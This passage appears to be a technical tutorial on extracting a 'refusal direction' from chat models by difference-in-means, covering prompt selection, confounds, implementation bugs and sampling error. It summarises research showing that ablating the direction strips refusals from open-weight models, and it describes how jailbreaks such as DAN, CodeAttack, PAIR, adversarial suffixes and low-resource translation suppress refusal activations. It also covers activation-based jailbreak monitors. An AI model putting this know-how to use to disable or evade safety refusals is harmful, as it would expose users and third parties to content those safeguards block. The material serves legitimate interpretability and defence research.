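# Extracting a refusal direction from a language model by difference-in-means

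## What a refusal direction is and why researchers extract one

A chat model is a language model further trained to hold a conversation, follow instructions and refuse some requests. It usually refuses to help with a burglary, for example. A refusal direction is a vector in the space of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) that measurably affects how often the model refuses. If researchers remove the vector's contribution from the activations, the model refuses much less often, and if they add the vector, it starts to refuse harmless requests.

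Researchers usually find such a vector by difference-in-means. They run the model on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, average the activations in each set, and subtract one average from the other. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the work is in choosing the prompts, deciding where in the network to take the activations, and testing whether the vector affects refusal.

### How a chat model processes a prompt

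The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (18 to 80 in the models discussed below), each with two parts. The attention part computes an update for each token from the vectors of that token and all earlier ones, which is how information moves from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), processes each token separately.

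Neither part replaces the token's vector. Each adds something to it. In the notation of *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector $x_\ell$ that enters layer $\ell$ at some token becomes

$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the attention update and $m_\ell$ the MLP update. The running vector at each token is the residual stream, an idea that the course notes of Bau Lab, an interpretability group, trace to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Because the layers only ever add, a vector that an experimenter inserts at one layer stays in the sum for all later layers unless some later update happens to cancel it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

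After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It selects one of these tokens as the first token of the reply, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

Chat models expect their input in a fixed format called the chat template. Typically, the software puts one marker before the user's instruction to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and then a third to open the assistant's turn. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls everything in the template after the instruction the post-instruction tokens. Much of the later work follows this paper's method.

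Researchers take activations from the fixed tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply for three reasons. These tokens come after the whole instruction, so attention can have carried information from any part of it forward to them; *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives the same reason for using the last token. The reply starts immediately after them, so whatever makes the model open with an apology must have taken effect by then. They are also the same for every prompt, so if the activations for two prompts differ at one of these positions, the difference must have come from the instruction rather than the token itself.

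### Directions and projections

An activation made of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Many researchers hypothesise that language models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that moving the point forwards or backwards along a direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found such directions for truth, humour and sentiment, among others. Whether every concept works this way is an open question, but extracting a refusal direction only requires the idea to hold well enough for refusal in the model being studied, which an experiment can check.

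The projection of an activation on a direction is the amount of that direction the activation contains. To compute it, scale the direction to length one, multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products:

$$\text{projection of } x \text{ on } \hat r \;=\; \hat r \cdot x$$

The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0) and 1 on the direction (0, 1). A projection is always a single number, and it can be negative. Some papers instead report the cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the length of the activation. It measures how closely the two vectors line up, regardless of size.

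### Difference-in-means

Fix one layer and one token position. Let $H$ be a set of harmful prompts, $B$ a set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ the activation that prompt $t$ produces at the chosen place. The difference-in-means vector is

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. Three harmful prompts give (3, 1), (5, 1) and (4, 4), and three harmless ones give (1, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3). The harmful mean is (4, 2) and the harmless mean is (1, 2). Their difference is (3, 0), which points along the first coordinate. The projections onto that direction are 3, 5 and 4 for the harmful prompts and 1, 0 and 2 for the harmless ones, so the two sets don't overlap.

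The second coordinate, which perhaps tracks prompt length, varies a good deal from prompt to prompt, but it averages 2 in both sets, so the subtraction removes it. The method is appealing because of this cancellation, but its main weakness is that only properties balanced between the sets cancel. If the harmful prompts had also been longer, with a second coordinate averaging 5, the difference would have been (3, 3), which reflects length as much as harm, and the formula gives no way to detect this.

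The vector's length is the distance between the two means, which is 3 in the example. Adding the whole vector to a harmless activation therefore shifts it by the same amount, and in the same direction, as going from the harmless mean to the harmful mean.

Averaging activations is simpler than training a classifier on them, and a 2023 blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, gives a theoretical argument for it. The model may rely on a concept that overlaps with the experimenter's "harmful" label without matching it, and the experimenter can't observe the linear function of the activations that expresses this concept. The argument assumes only that this function predicts the experimenter's labels better than a constant guess would. For most standard measures of prediction error, it follows that moving an activation along the difference-in-means vector raises the output of every function that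 meets this condition.

No other direction has that guarantee. In the toy example, a function with coefficients (1, −2) meets the condition once suitably scaled and shifted. A step along (1, 0) raises it, but a step along the diagonal (1, 1) lowers it. But the theorem establishes only the sign of the change in a linear function, so it doesn't guarantee that the later layers of a real model will respond to the change by refusing.

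### From steering vectors to a refusal direction

Researchers changed models' behaviour by adding a difference of activations before they applied the technique to refusal. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) presented Activation Addition, which takes a single pair of contrasting prompts, subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt. Because the method uses only one pair, the resulting vector includes any other differences between the two prompts along with the intended contrast.

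In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed each steering vector by averaging activation differences over hundreds of prompt pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question but ended with different answer letters, so subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's cancelled nearly everything except the chosen answer. Refusal was one of the seven behaviours they steered. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the refusing answer was 0.78 without intervention, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The vector therefore affected refusal on a multiple-choice test, but Arditi and colleagues later noted that it did not control refusal well in long free-form replies.

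In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed studying a model mainly through its representations, both to read what they contain and to control its behaviour. One of their examples comes close to a refusal direction. They ran Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on 64 harmful and 64 benign instructions, paired them off, and took the main axis of variation among the differences between their representations. The resulting vector classified new instructions as harmful or harmless with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they appended nonsense text that got past the model's refusals in the vast majority of cases. The activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests when the model complied with the harmful ones, which suggests that representing a request as harmful is separate from refusing it.

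Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and reported one direction in each that mediates refusal. This causal claim is stronger than saying the direction separates two sets of prompts, since a vector can separate them perfectly without influencing the reply. Erasing the direction from the activations lowered refusal rates on 100 harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Each model has its own direction, so researchers must extract it separately for each one.

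*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* describes its method as "more of an existence proof that such a direction exists" than a careful study of how to extract one. The procedure relies on several heuristics and is probably not optimal, and the result may not carry over to larger or proprietary models. The paper uses "refusal direction" as a functional name, since the vector might represent harm, danger, or something with no neat description in words. It also showed that refusal is easy to remove from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Later papers dispute whether a single direction is enough, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that chain-of-thought, the reasoning some models write out before they answer, disrupts simple steering along it.

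### What researchers use it for

Much of the later interest comes from jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Researchers can use a refusal direction to look for the point where refusal failed. Arditi and colleagues studied one nonsense suffix that worked on the smallest Qwen model. Harmful prompts normally produced activations closely aligned with the refusal direction, and a random suffix of the same length barely changed that. The effective suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless prompts. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. Arditi and colleagues don't claim a general explanation from this one case. It does fit with the Vicuna result if harmfulness and refusal have separate representations, since a suffix could then suppress the refusal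 representation without changing the harmfulness one.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, found something similar across languages. When they translated harmful prompts out of English, the share that Llama 3.1 8B complied with rose from about 8% in languages with plentiful training data to over 70% in languages with little. For the middle group, which includes Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, simple classifiers could still tell from the activations that a prompt was harmful. The projection on the refusal direction was just too small to set off a refusal. (They built their direction from prompts the model had refused and prompts it had complied with, a slightly different contrast from harmful against harmless.)

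A low projection on the refusal direction explains why some jailbreaks succeed, but not all. *HARC* (2026) compares how three attacks affect the refusal and harmfulness directions while the model processes the prompt. DAN, a role-play prompt, suppressed the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both. PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness direction and activated the refusal direction, yet still succeeded.

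Such findings may not generalize to other models. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models and measured which jailbreak prompts each one failed to refuse. The results correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, but at 0.811 between models that shared only the training data and had different random seeds. The study measured replies rather than refusal directions, and its models had at most a billion parameters. Still, an explanation of why a jailbreak works on one checkpoint may partly reflect chance in that checkpoint's training.

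Monitoring is the second use. If jailbreaks leave a trace in the activations, a detector can look for it before the model writes anything. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) measures the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction at every layer and flags prompts whose pattern is unusual. The most promising result, from *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), uses a harm direction instead of a refusal direction. A monitor based on it caught every attacked harmful prompt in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no false alarms. Adding the same direction to restore refusal worked much less well in that model. The best settings restored 71 to 83% of refusals on harmful prompts, but the model then also refused 40 to 50% of benign ones.

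The third use is safety training. After analysing jailbreaks, *HARC* introduces a training method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that activating one should also activate the other. Researchers also use the refusal direction as a measure in studies of other topics. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) uses it as a proxy for refusal when examining the side effects of vectors meant to change other traits, and *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts it from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts to study how refusal depends on the character a model adopts. An error in extracting the direction would carry over into all of these uses.

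### The extraction in outline

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts and put each one into the model's chat template.
2. Run the model on all of them and record the residual stream at every layer and every post-instruction token.
3. At each layer and position, subtract the harmless mean from the harmful mean. Each result is a candidate direction.
4. On prompts held back for the purpose, measure how much refusal drops when a candidate is absent and how much it rises when the candidate is added.
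5. Keep the candidate with the strongest effect among those that leave replies to harmless prompts nearly unchanged.
6. Check the winner on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

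## Choosing the harmful and harmless prompts

Most researchers who extract a refusal direction take their prompts from public datasets built for other purposes, often using the combination that Arditi and colleagues chose in 2024. That combination has 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for computing the candidate directions, and another 32 of each for choosing among them.

### The standard sets

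The 128 harmful prompts are a random sample from three collections: AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions from a 2023 paper on jailbreak suffixes; MaliciousInstruct, from another 2023 jailbreak study; and TDC2023, from a competition. The harmful validation prompts come from HarmBench, a benchmark for automated attacks on models. All the harmless prompts come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions from Stanford. A typical harmful prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, and a typical harmless one asks for two benefits of going to college.

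Using several sources of harmful prompts covers more topics and writers, so the quirks of any one source affect the average less. Taking the validation prompts from HarmBench adds a check, because a candidate direction that mostly reflects AdvBench's phrasing should do worse on prompts from a different collection. The harmless prompts lack this check, since the training and validation sets both come from Alpaca. Arditi and colleagues left out HarmBench prompts about copyright and prompts that need an accompanying text, which would have made them much longer than the rest.

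They also made sure that no instruction appeared in more than one of the training, validation and evaluation sets. Otherwise a direction could score well simply because the test prompts were included in the averages used to compute it.

The last step is to filter the prompts separately for each model. For each prompt, Arditi and colleagues compute the refusal metric, which is the log-odds that the reply's first token is one that usually opens a refusal. A score of zero means a probability of one half. They drop harmful prompts that score below zero and harmless prompts that score above it. If the model answers a harmful prompt, its activations may contain no refusal to find, and the prompt can't be used to measure how far an intervention lowers refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe this filter for their validation and test prompts. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*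 (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also dropped harmful prompts with negative scores before sampling its training set. Two models can therefore end up with different prompts from the same sources.

Later studies use the same method with small changes. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* keeps the sources and the 128/32 split. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* takes all its harmful prompts from AdvBench and all its harmless ones from Alpaca. It gives both sets the same system prompt (a general instruction placed before the user's message), which removes one possible difference between them. But with only one harmful source, anything that distinguishes AdvBench's writing from Alpaca's becomes part of the direction.

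### How other differences get into the direction

Any property that isn't balanced between the two sets ends up in the direction. Suppose that harm shifts the activations by (3, 0), and that the harmful prompts also happen to have a different style, which shifts them by (0, 2). The computed vector is then (3, 2), and its cosine with the intended direction (1, 0) is

$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2}} \approx 0.83$$

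This error matters in practice. Directional ablation sets an activation's projection on the computed direction to zero. Applied to an activation that contains only the harm shift, (3, 0), it leaves about (0.92, −1.38). This removes only 69% of the harm component (the square of the cosine) and moves the style coordinate, which should have stayed at zero. A disappointing ablation result can therefore come from the prompts rather than the model. The error also affects measurements, since a harmless prompt in the harmful set's style, (0, 2), has a projection of 1.11 rather than 0.

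Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of (3, 2). Trying other layers and token positions doesn't help either if the style difference is present at all of them.

In the standard sets, harmful prompts may ask for a procedure more often than harmless ones do. Arditi and colleagues print five random prompts from each training set. Only harmful prompts ask for how-to instructions in some form (three of the five), and only harmless prompts ask the model to analyse or rewrite a quoted sentence (two of the five). Ten prompts are very weak evidence, but they make requests for a procedure a plausible confound, which a researcher could reduce by adding harmless how-to questions.

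The format of a question can matter as much as its content. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice benchmark questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity and made them open questions by removing the answer options. In Llama 3.1 8B, the open questions that the model refused most of the time had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. The same questions in multiple-choice form were at about 0.035, close to the benign control prompts at 0.03 and far below the harmful reference prompts at 0.34. Qwen3 8B showed the same ordering, but much more weakly and noisily. If a harmful set mixed the two formats, the multiple-choice questions would pull its average towards the harmless one. If the harmful and harmless sets used different formats, the difference in format would become part of the direction.

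### Labelling by harm or by behaviour

The standard sets group prompts by what they ask for, but a researcher can instead group them by whether the model refuses them. Epifantsev and colleagues did this with BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset.

Both sets of prompts come from the same dataset, so they are less likely to differ in genre the way AdvBench and Alpaca do. The labels also match the behaviour under study, refusal. But the prompts a model refuses are probably more blatant than the ones it answers, or concentrated in certain topics, so severity may replace style as the main confound. The prompts also have to be relabelled for each model.

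The standard recipe combines the two approaches. With the full filter in place, the model refuses every harmful prompt and answers every harmless one, so averaging over these prompts cannot separate a direction for harm from a direction for refusal. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers or harmless prompts that it refuses.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides evidence for this distinction. It extracts one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to Llama 3's activations on harmless instructions made the model refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. But the two directions pushed the model towards opposite behaviours when a question, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, followed the instruction. In Qwen2 and Llama 2, the harmfulness direction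 also induced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction. So a prompt set that mainly captures harmfulness could produce a convincing "refusal direction" in one model and a poor one in another.

### What borderline prompts add

Some harmless requests sound dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates them by putting alarming words in innocent contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive games, "morphine" in academic chemistry, or "liquidate assets" in venture capital. If the harmless set includes prompts like these, alarming words appear in both sets, and their effect on the mean activations at least partly cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

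The usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts seems to capture harm more than vocabulary. When *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* varied harm and alarming wording separately, the refusal direction was closer to the harm direction (cosine 0.34) than to the wording direction (0.13).

Models wrongly refuse some borderline prompts, which complicates the labelling. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared activations in three models and found that these over-refused prompts resemble malicious prompts more closely than ordinary prompts do. The standard filter discards them because they are harmless but score above zero, and it keeps only the borderline prompts that the model handles correctly. Labelling by behaviour puts the over-refused prompts on the refused side, where they are especially useful because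 the model refuses them even though they are harmless.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built one of their directions from over-refusals on XSTest, a test suite of harmless prompts that sound unsafe. When they ablated it, Qwen 7B stopped refusing 73.5% of harmful prompts, Llama 3 8B 32.9% and Gemma 2 9B 4.0%. The Qwen result is hard to explain if the direction represents only harm. In Gemma, the same prompts produced a direction that was nearly useless for removing refusals.

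### Matching the prompts one by one

Balancing the harmful and harmless sets on average requires knowing which features to balance. The alternative is to pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that differs from it as little as possible. Ifebi and colleagues did this for 385 AdvBench prompts. They used GPT-5.4 to replace the harmful phrase in each prompt with a benign one, and human reviewers then confirmed that sentence structure and length had stayed the same.

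Changing the phrase can still change the topic. *Safety for Whom?* includes pairs that also hold the topic fixed. Both prompts in a pair name the same event or institution, but one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) examines whether models use the same direction when they refuse because a request is unsafe and when they refuse because they don't know the answer. Existing datasets for the two cases differ in topic, structure and wording, so Son, Kim and colleagues wrote prompts in groups of four from shared templates, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. In each group, one prompt names a real and sensitive target, another names a fictional one, and each has a control in which a small edit makes the question fine to answer.

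Of 384 candidate pairs, 269 led to groups that passed the automated checks. The researchers then kept only the 213 groups in which all six models in the study refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Every model's direction therefore comes from the same prompts. However, this filter keeps only clear-cut cases, so the results may not hold for ambiguous ones.

For each type of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the control activations from the refusal activations and averaged the differences. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, at the layer where they were most similar. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts. The effect was large in the Llama model that the researchers had further trained to refuse and smaller in its Gemma counterpart.

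The paper also includes a check meant to rule out shared templates as the explanation for the overlap, but the check doesn't work. If templates were responsible, the activations for the two control prompts should be at least as similar to each other as those for the two refusal prompts. The controls are in fact more similar in all six models, with similarities in Llama 3 of 0.94 for the controls and 0.90 for the refusals. Subtraction protects better against the effect of templates because it cancels most of what a prompt shares with its control. It wouldn't cancel a difference that both pairs share, for instance if the refusal prompts tended to name more unusual things than the controls.

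This experiment compares two reasons for refusing, using matched prompts for each. It doesn't compare matched prompts with AdvBench and Alpaca, so it doesn't show how much of the standard direction reflects prompt style.

### One category or many

A prompt set can also be too narrow. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with self-reference refusals in Gemma 2 9B. The directions for the two categories had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The standard harmful-minus-harmless direction had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the harmful-request direction and 0.24 with the self-reference direction. Ablating each category's direction selectively reduced that category's refusals. A direction extracted from harmful prompts therefore mostly captures refusal of harmful requests and may miss refusals for other reasons.

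Joad and colleagues tested the effect of using a broader range of prompts. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, using 32 prompts per side. They computed one more direction from a pool that mixed prompts from all 11. The table gives the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model no longer refused under ablation.

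| Prompts behind the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Best single kind for that model | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture wins in every model, by a huge margin in Gemma.

The ranking is more believable than the exact figures of 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8%. The paper also reports that ablating the general safety direction made refusals of safety-style prompts collapse, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

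Using the same harmless pool for different categories can make their directions look more alike than they are. Most of Joad and colleagues' directions share a pool, so any difference between two of these directions must come from the refused prompts. But any quirk of the pool enters all of them. Suppose two categories shift the activations by (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), which have a cosine of 0, and a quirk of the harmless pool adds (0, 0, 3) to both differences. The computed vectors are then (3, 0, 3) and (0, 3, 3), with a cosine of 0.5. The cosines in the study are typically 0.4 to 0.6, so some of that similarity could come from the pool.

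*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* avoids this problem by contrasting its two refusal categories with each other. Along the resulting axis, harmful requests average +81, self-reference requests −78, and normal prompts about +3. That separation can't come from a shared harmless baseline, because the contrast doesn't use one.

### Other languages

Wang and colleagues translated the 2024 prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate, filtered the harmful prompts separately in each language, and sampled 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts for training. They tested the directions on 572 harmful prompts per language, using a classifier to determine whether the model had complied.

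Ablating the direction extracted from English prompts raised compliance with harmful prompts in every language and model tested. Directions extracted from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. When any of these three was ablated, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in the languages where the models normally refuse reliably. Adding the English direction made Gemma 2 9B comply with none of the harmful prompts in most languages. The directions were also close to parallel across languages.

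The exception was Yoruba, in which Gemma 2 complied with 57% of the harmful prompts before any intervention, compared with 0.4% in English. Ablating the English refusal direction raised compliance in Yoruba to 87%, while adding it lowered compliance only to 28%. A refusal direction from another language has less effect in a language where the model has barely learned to refuse.

These results show that the direction doesn't depend much on the language of the prompts. They are weaker evidence about the other confounds, because every language used translations of the same AdvBench-style and Alpaca prompts. If the harmful prompts ask for procedures more often than the harmless ones in English, they also do in Thai, and a direction that partly represents "asks for a procedure" would transfer just as well.

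### Signs of a bad prompt set

The quickest check, which can be done without the language model, is to train a simple classifier on surface features such as length, punctuation and sentence form, and see whether it can tell the two sets apart. Some difference in vocabulary is unavoidable, since harmful requests mention harmful things, but length alone shouldn't predict the label.

A researcher can test for a specific confound by computing its direction and comparing it with the refusal direction. For the how-to confound, the researcher subtracts the mean activation on other harmless prompts from the mean on harmless how-to questions, then takes the cosine between the two directions. In the earlier example, the style direction (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.55 with the contaminated vector (3, 2) and zero with the clean vector (3, 0). If the cosine is high, the researcher has reason to rebalance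 the sets and extract the refusal direction again. Replacing Alpaca with another source of harmless prompts tests for confounds more broadly. If the refusal direction then changes a lot, much of it came from Alpaca.

Losing many prompts during filtering is another warning sign. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of the harmful test prompts in Yoruba, so filtering out the prompts it answers would probably discard most of such a set. The few left would be an unrepresentative sample of harmful prompts.

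Clean separation between the harmful and harmless sets is only weak evidence that the prompts were well chosen. Wang and colleagues measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two clusters are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B the score was 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, although the model refuses reliably in German and rarely in Yoruba.

A direction's ability to induce refusal is also weak evidence that its training prompts were varied enough. When Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions to Gemma 2 at high strength, each raised refusal to at least 92% on harmful prompts and 93% on benign ones, including the direction from incomplete questions. Ablating each of these directions stopped between 0 and 14% of refusals, while ablating the mixed direction stopped 81%. Ablating a direction and testing the model on kinds of harmful request that the training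 prompts didn't cover is therefore a much better way to detect a narrow prompt set.

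## Computing the candidate directions

Computing the candidate directions takes one forward pass per prompt and a subtraction. For 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, that is 256 passes, and the model doesn't need to generate any replies. Bugs rarely cause a crash, and most still produce a vector with the right dimension and a plausible length, so finding them takes deliberate checks.

### The grid of candidates

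The software first puts each instruction into the model's chat template, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and splits the text into tokens. In Llama 3 8B, five tokens follow the instruction: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. Researchers usually count them from the end, so position −1 is the last token before the reply and position −5 is the marker that ends the user's turn.

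During the forward pass, the software copies the residual stream at the start of each layer, before attention and the MLP add to it. At each position and layer, subtracting the mean activation for harmless prompts from the mean for harmful prompts gives one candidate direction. With 5 positions and 32 layers, Llama 3 8B has 160 candidates, each a vector of 4,096 numbers. A deeper model or a longer template gives more candidates.

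Five of the 160 candidate directions are always zero. At the start of the first layer, the residual stream contains only the token's embedding, a fixed vector for each token. The template tokens are the same for every prompt, so the two means are identical. This holds for the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, which add word-order information in attention rather than in the embedding. These five can't be refusal directions, but they are useful for finding bugs.

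Saving every activation for 256 prompts takes about 670 megabytes in single precision, which most machines can handle. With larger models or many more prompts, it is easier to keep running means. Spectre's *Stats Mean*, the documentation for a running-mean class in a software library, gives this update after each batch:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{n_{\text{batch}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\,(\mu_{\text{batch}} - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

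Here $n_{\text{total}}$ includes the current batch. If 32 prompts average 4 in some coordinate and the next 16 average 1, the new mean over all 48 prompts is 4 + (16/48)(1 − 4) = 3. Weighting the two batch means equally would incorrectly give 2.5, and this mistake is easy to make when the last batch is smaller than the rest.

Running means discard the spread of the activations, which a researcher needs to estimate sampling error. A compromise that needs little extra memory is to keep separate running means for two random halves of each set.

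### What the length of a candidate means

A candidate's length is the distance between the harmful and harmless means. Lengths at different layers aren't comparable, so the longest candidate isn't necessarily the strongest. Activations usually get longer as successive layers add to them, and the distances between them tend to grow too. Each layer also rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so a shift of a given length has less effect when the activation is already long.

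Suppose activations have an average length of 20 at layer 10 and 100 at layer 25, and the candidates at those layers have lengths of 5 and 12. The layer 25 candidate is more than twice as long, but it is only 12% of the average activation length, compared with 25% at layer 10. These percentages don't show whether later layers use the difference to produce a refusal; testing that requires an intervention.

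Scale also varies between models. Joad and colleagues scaled each direction to length one and then searched for a multiplier that reliably made the model refuse. They settled on 100 for Gemma 2 9B, 15 for Qwen 7B and 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. These multipliers span a 40-fold range, so one model's multiplier can't be used to predict another's. The range probably has more to do with the size of each model's activations than with how readily it refuses.

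Activation addition can use the vector at its original length. Directional ablation needs the unit vector $\hat r$:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If a researcher forgets to normalise a vector of length $L$, the ablation formula multiplies the component along the direction by $1 - L^2$ instead of setting it to zero. With a length of 3, a projection of 4 becomes −32. The model will probably produce nonsense, and a careless reader could conclude that the direction was essential to the model's language ability. Measuring the projection after ablation reveals the mistake, since the projection should be zero up to rounding.

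### Errors that leave a plausible vector

Software usually runs prompts in batches and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. With left padding, the template tokens line up at the right-hand edge, so position −1 is the same token in every prompt. With right padding, position −1 is a padding token in all but the longest prompts. These padding tokens come after the instruction, so attention can still carry information about harm to them. A vector computed there may therefore separate the two sets well, even though the model doesn't use that position when it starts its reply.

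This error is detectable at the first layer, where all prompts should have identical activations at each post-instruction position. If they don't, the software is reading different tokens. Comparing individual prompts is safer than comparing the two means, because the means would match if both sets had the same mixture of wrong tokens. Left padding can also fail if the model attends to the padding, which the first-layer check won't detect. Running one prompt alone and again in a batch with longer prompts can reveal this, because the activations should agree apart from small rounding differences.

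The software might apply the wrong template, for example by using another model's markers, leaving out the marker for the assistant's turn, inserting a default system prompt, or adding the start-of-text token twice. The mistake affects both sets of prompts, so much of its direct effect cancels in the subtraction and the vector looks normal. But the vector then describes the model's response to input it won't receive in ordinary use.

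The simplest way to check the chat template is to decode the tokens of one prompt and read the text. Another check is to generate a few replies from exactly these tokens. If the model continues the user's message, or answers harmful prompts that it normally refuses, the template is probably wrong. A direction that works on prompts in the extraction format but fails in the ordinary chat interface also suggests a template error.

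Summing activations in low precision can make the mean wrong. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant decimal digits. That is usually precise enough for a single activation but not for a running total. If a program repeatedly adds 1 in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because the next number the format can hold is 258 and 257 rounds down to 256. The computed mean of 512 ones is therefore 0.5 instead of 1.

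Subtraction makes rounding errors worse when the means are large and close together. Between 64 and 128, bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 0.5. Means of 100.3 and 100.1 become 100.5 and 100.0, which turns a difference of 0.2 into 0.5.

Single precision is much safer, but it can also fail over long sums. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Mean is not 0 after subtracting mean*, a user averaged over 178,741 entries and found that the centred data still had a mean of 0.11. Converting the data to double precision brought it to zero. A refusal direction involves far fewer prompts, but double precision is still worth using because it adds almost no overhead here. Shuffling the prompts and recomputing the means tests for the problem, since the order shouldn't matter and any visible change comes from rounding.

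Caples and Neuhaus describe "outlier channels", coordinates of the residual stream whose values are much larger than the rest. One such channel can dominate a candidate direction. If a coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 across prompts, its mean over 32 prompts has a standard error of about 3.5, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of 5. If the true difference vector has a length of 10, chance variation in this one coordinate, out of thousands, is half as large as the signal.

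An outlier channel can account for much of a candidate's squared length. If 4,096 coordinates contributed equally, each would account for about 0.02% of it, so a single coordinate that accounts for 30% is worth checking. Candidates from many layers and positions may also look nearly parallel simply because they share the same large coordinate. An outlier channel can carry real information about the prompt, so before deleting it, it is better to set the coordinate to zero in a copy of the vector and test whether the copy works as well as the original.

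### How many prompts are enough

Even a correctly computed candidate has sampling error, because another random sample of prompts would give slightly different means. Let $\delta$ be the true difference, which the method would find with unlimited prompts from the same sources, and let $d$ be its length. The estimate is $\delta + e$, where $e$ is the combined error of the two means.

Let $V_H$ be the total variance of the harmful activations, which is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates, and $V_B$ the same for the harmless ones. Averaging over $n$ independent prompts divides the variance by $n$, so the expected squared length of $e$ is $V_H/n_H + V_B/n_B$. When the error is spread over thousands of dimensions, only a small part of it is likely to lie along $\delta$. Treating the two as perpendicular gives, by Pythagoras, the approximate cosine between the estimated and true directions:

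$$\cos \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + V_H/n_H + V_B/n_B}}$$

Suppose the true difference in means has length 10 and the activations have a total variance of 400 on each side. With 32 prompts per side, each noise term is 400/32 = 12.5, so the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 10/√(100 + 12.5 + 12.5), or 0.89.

| Prompts per side | Cosine with true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Length of estimate |
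|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 11.2 |
| 128 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 10.3 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 10.1 |

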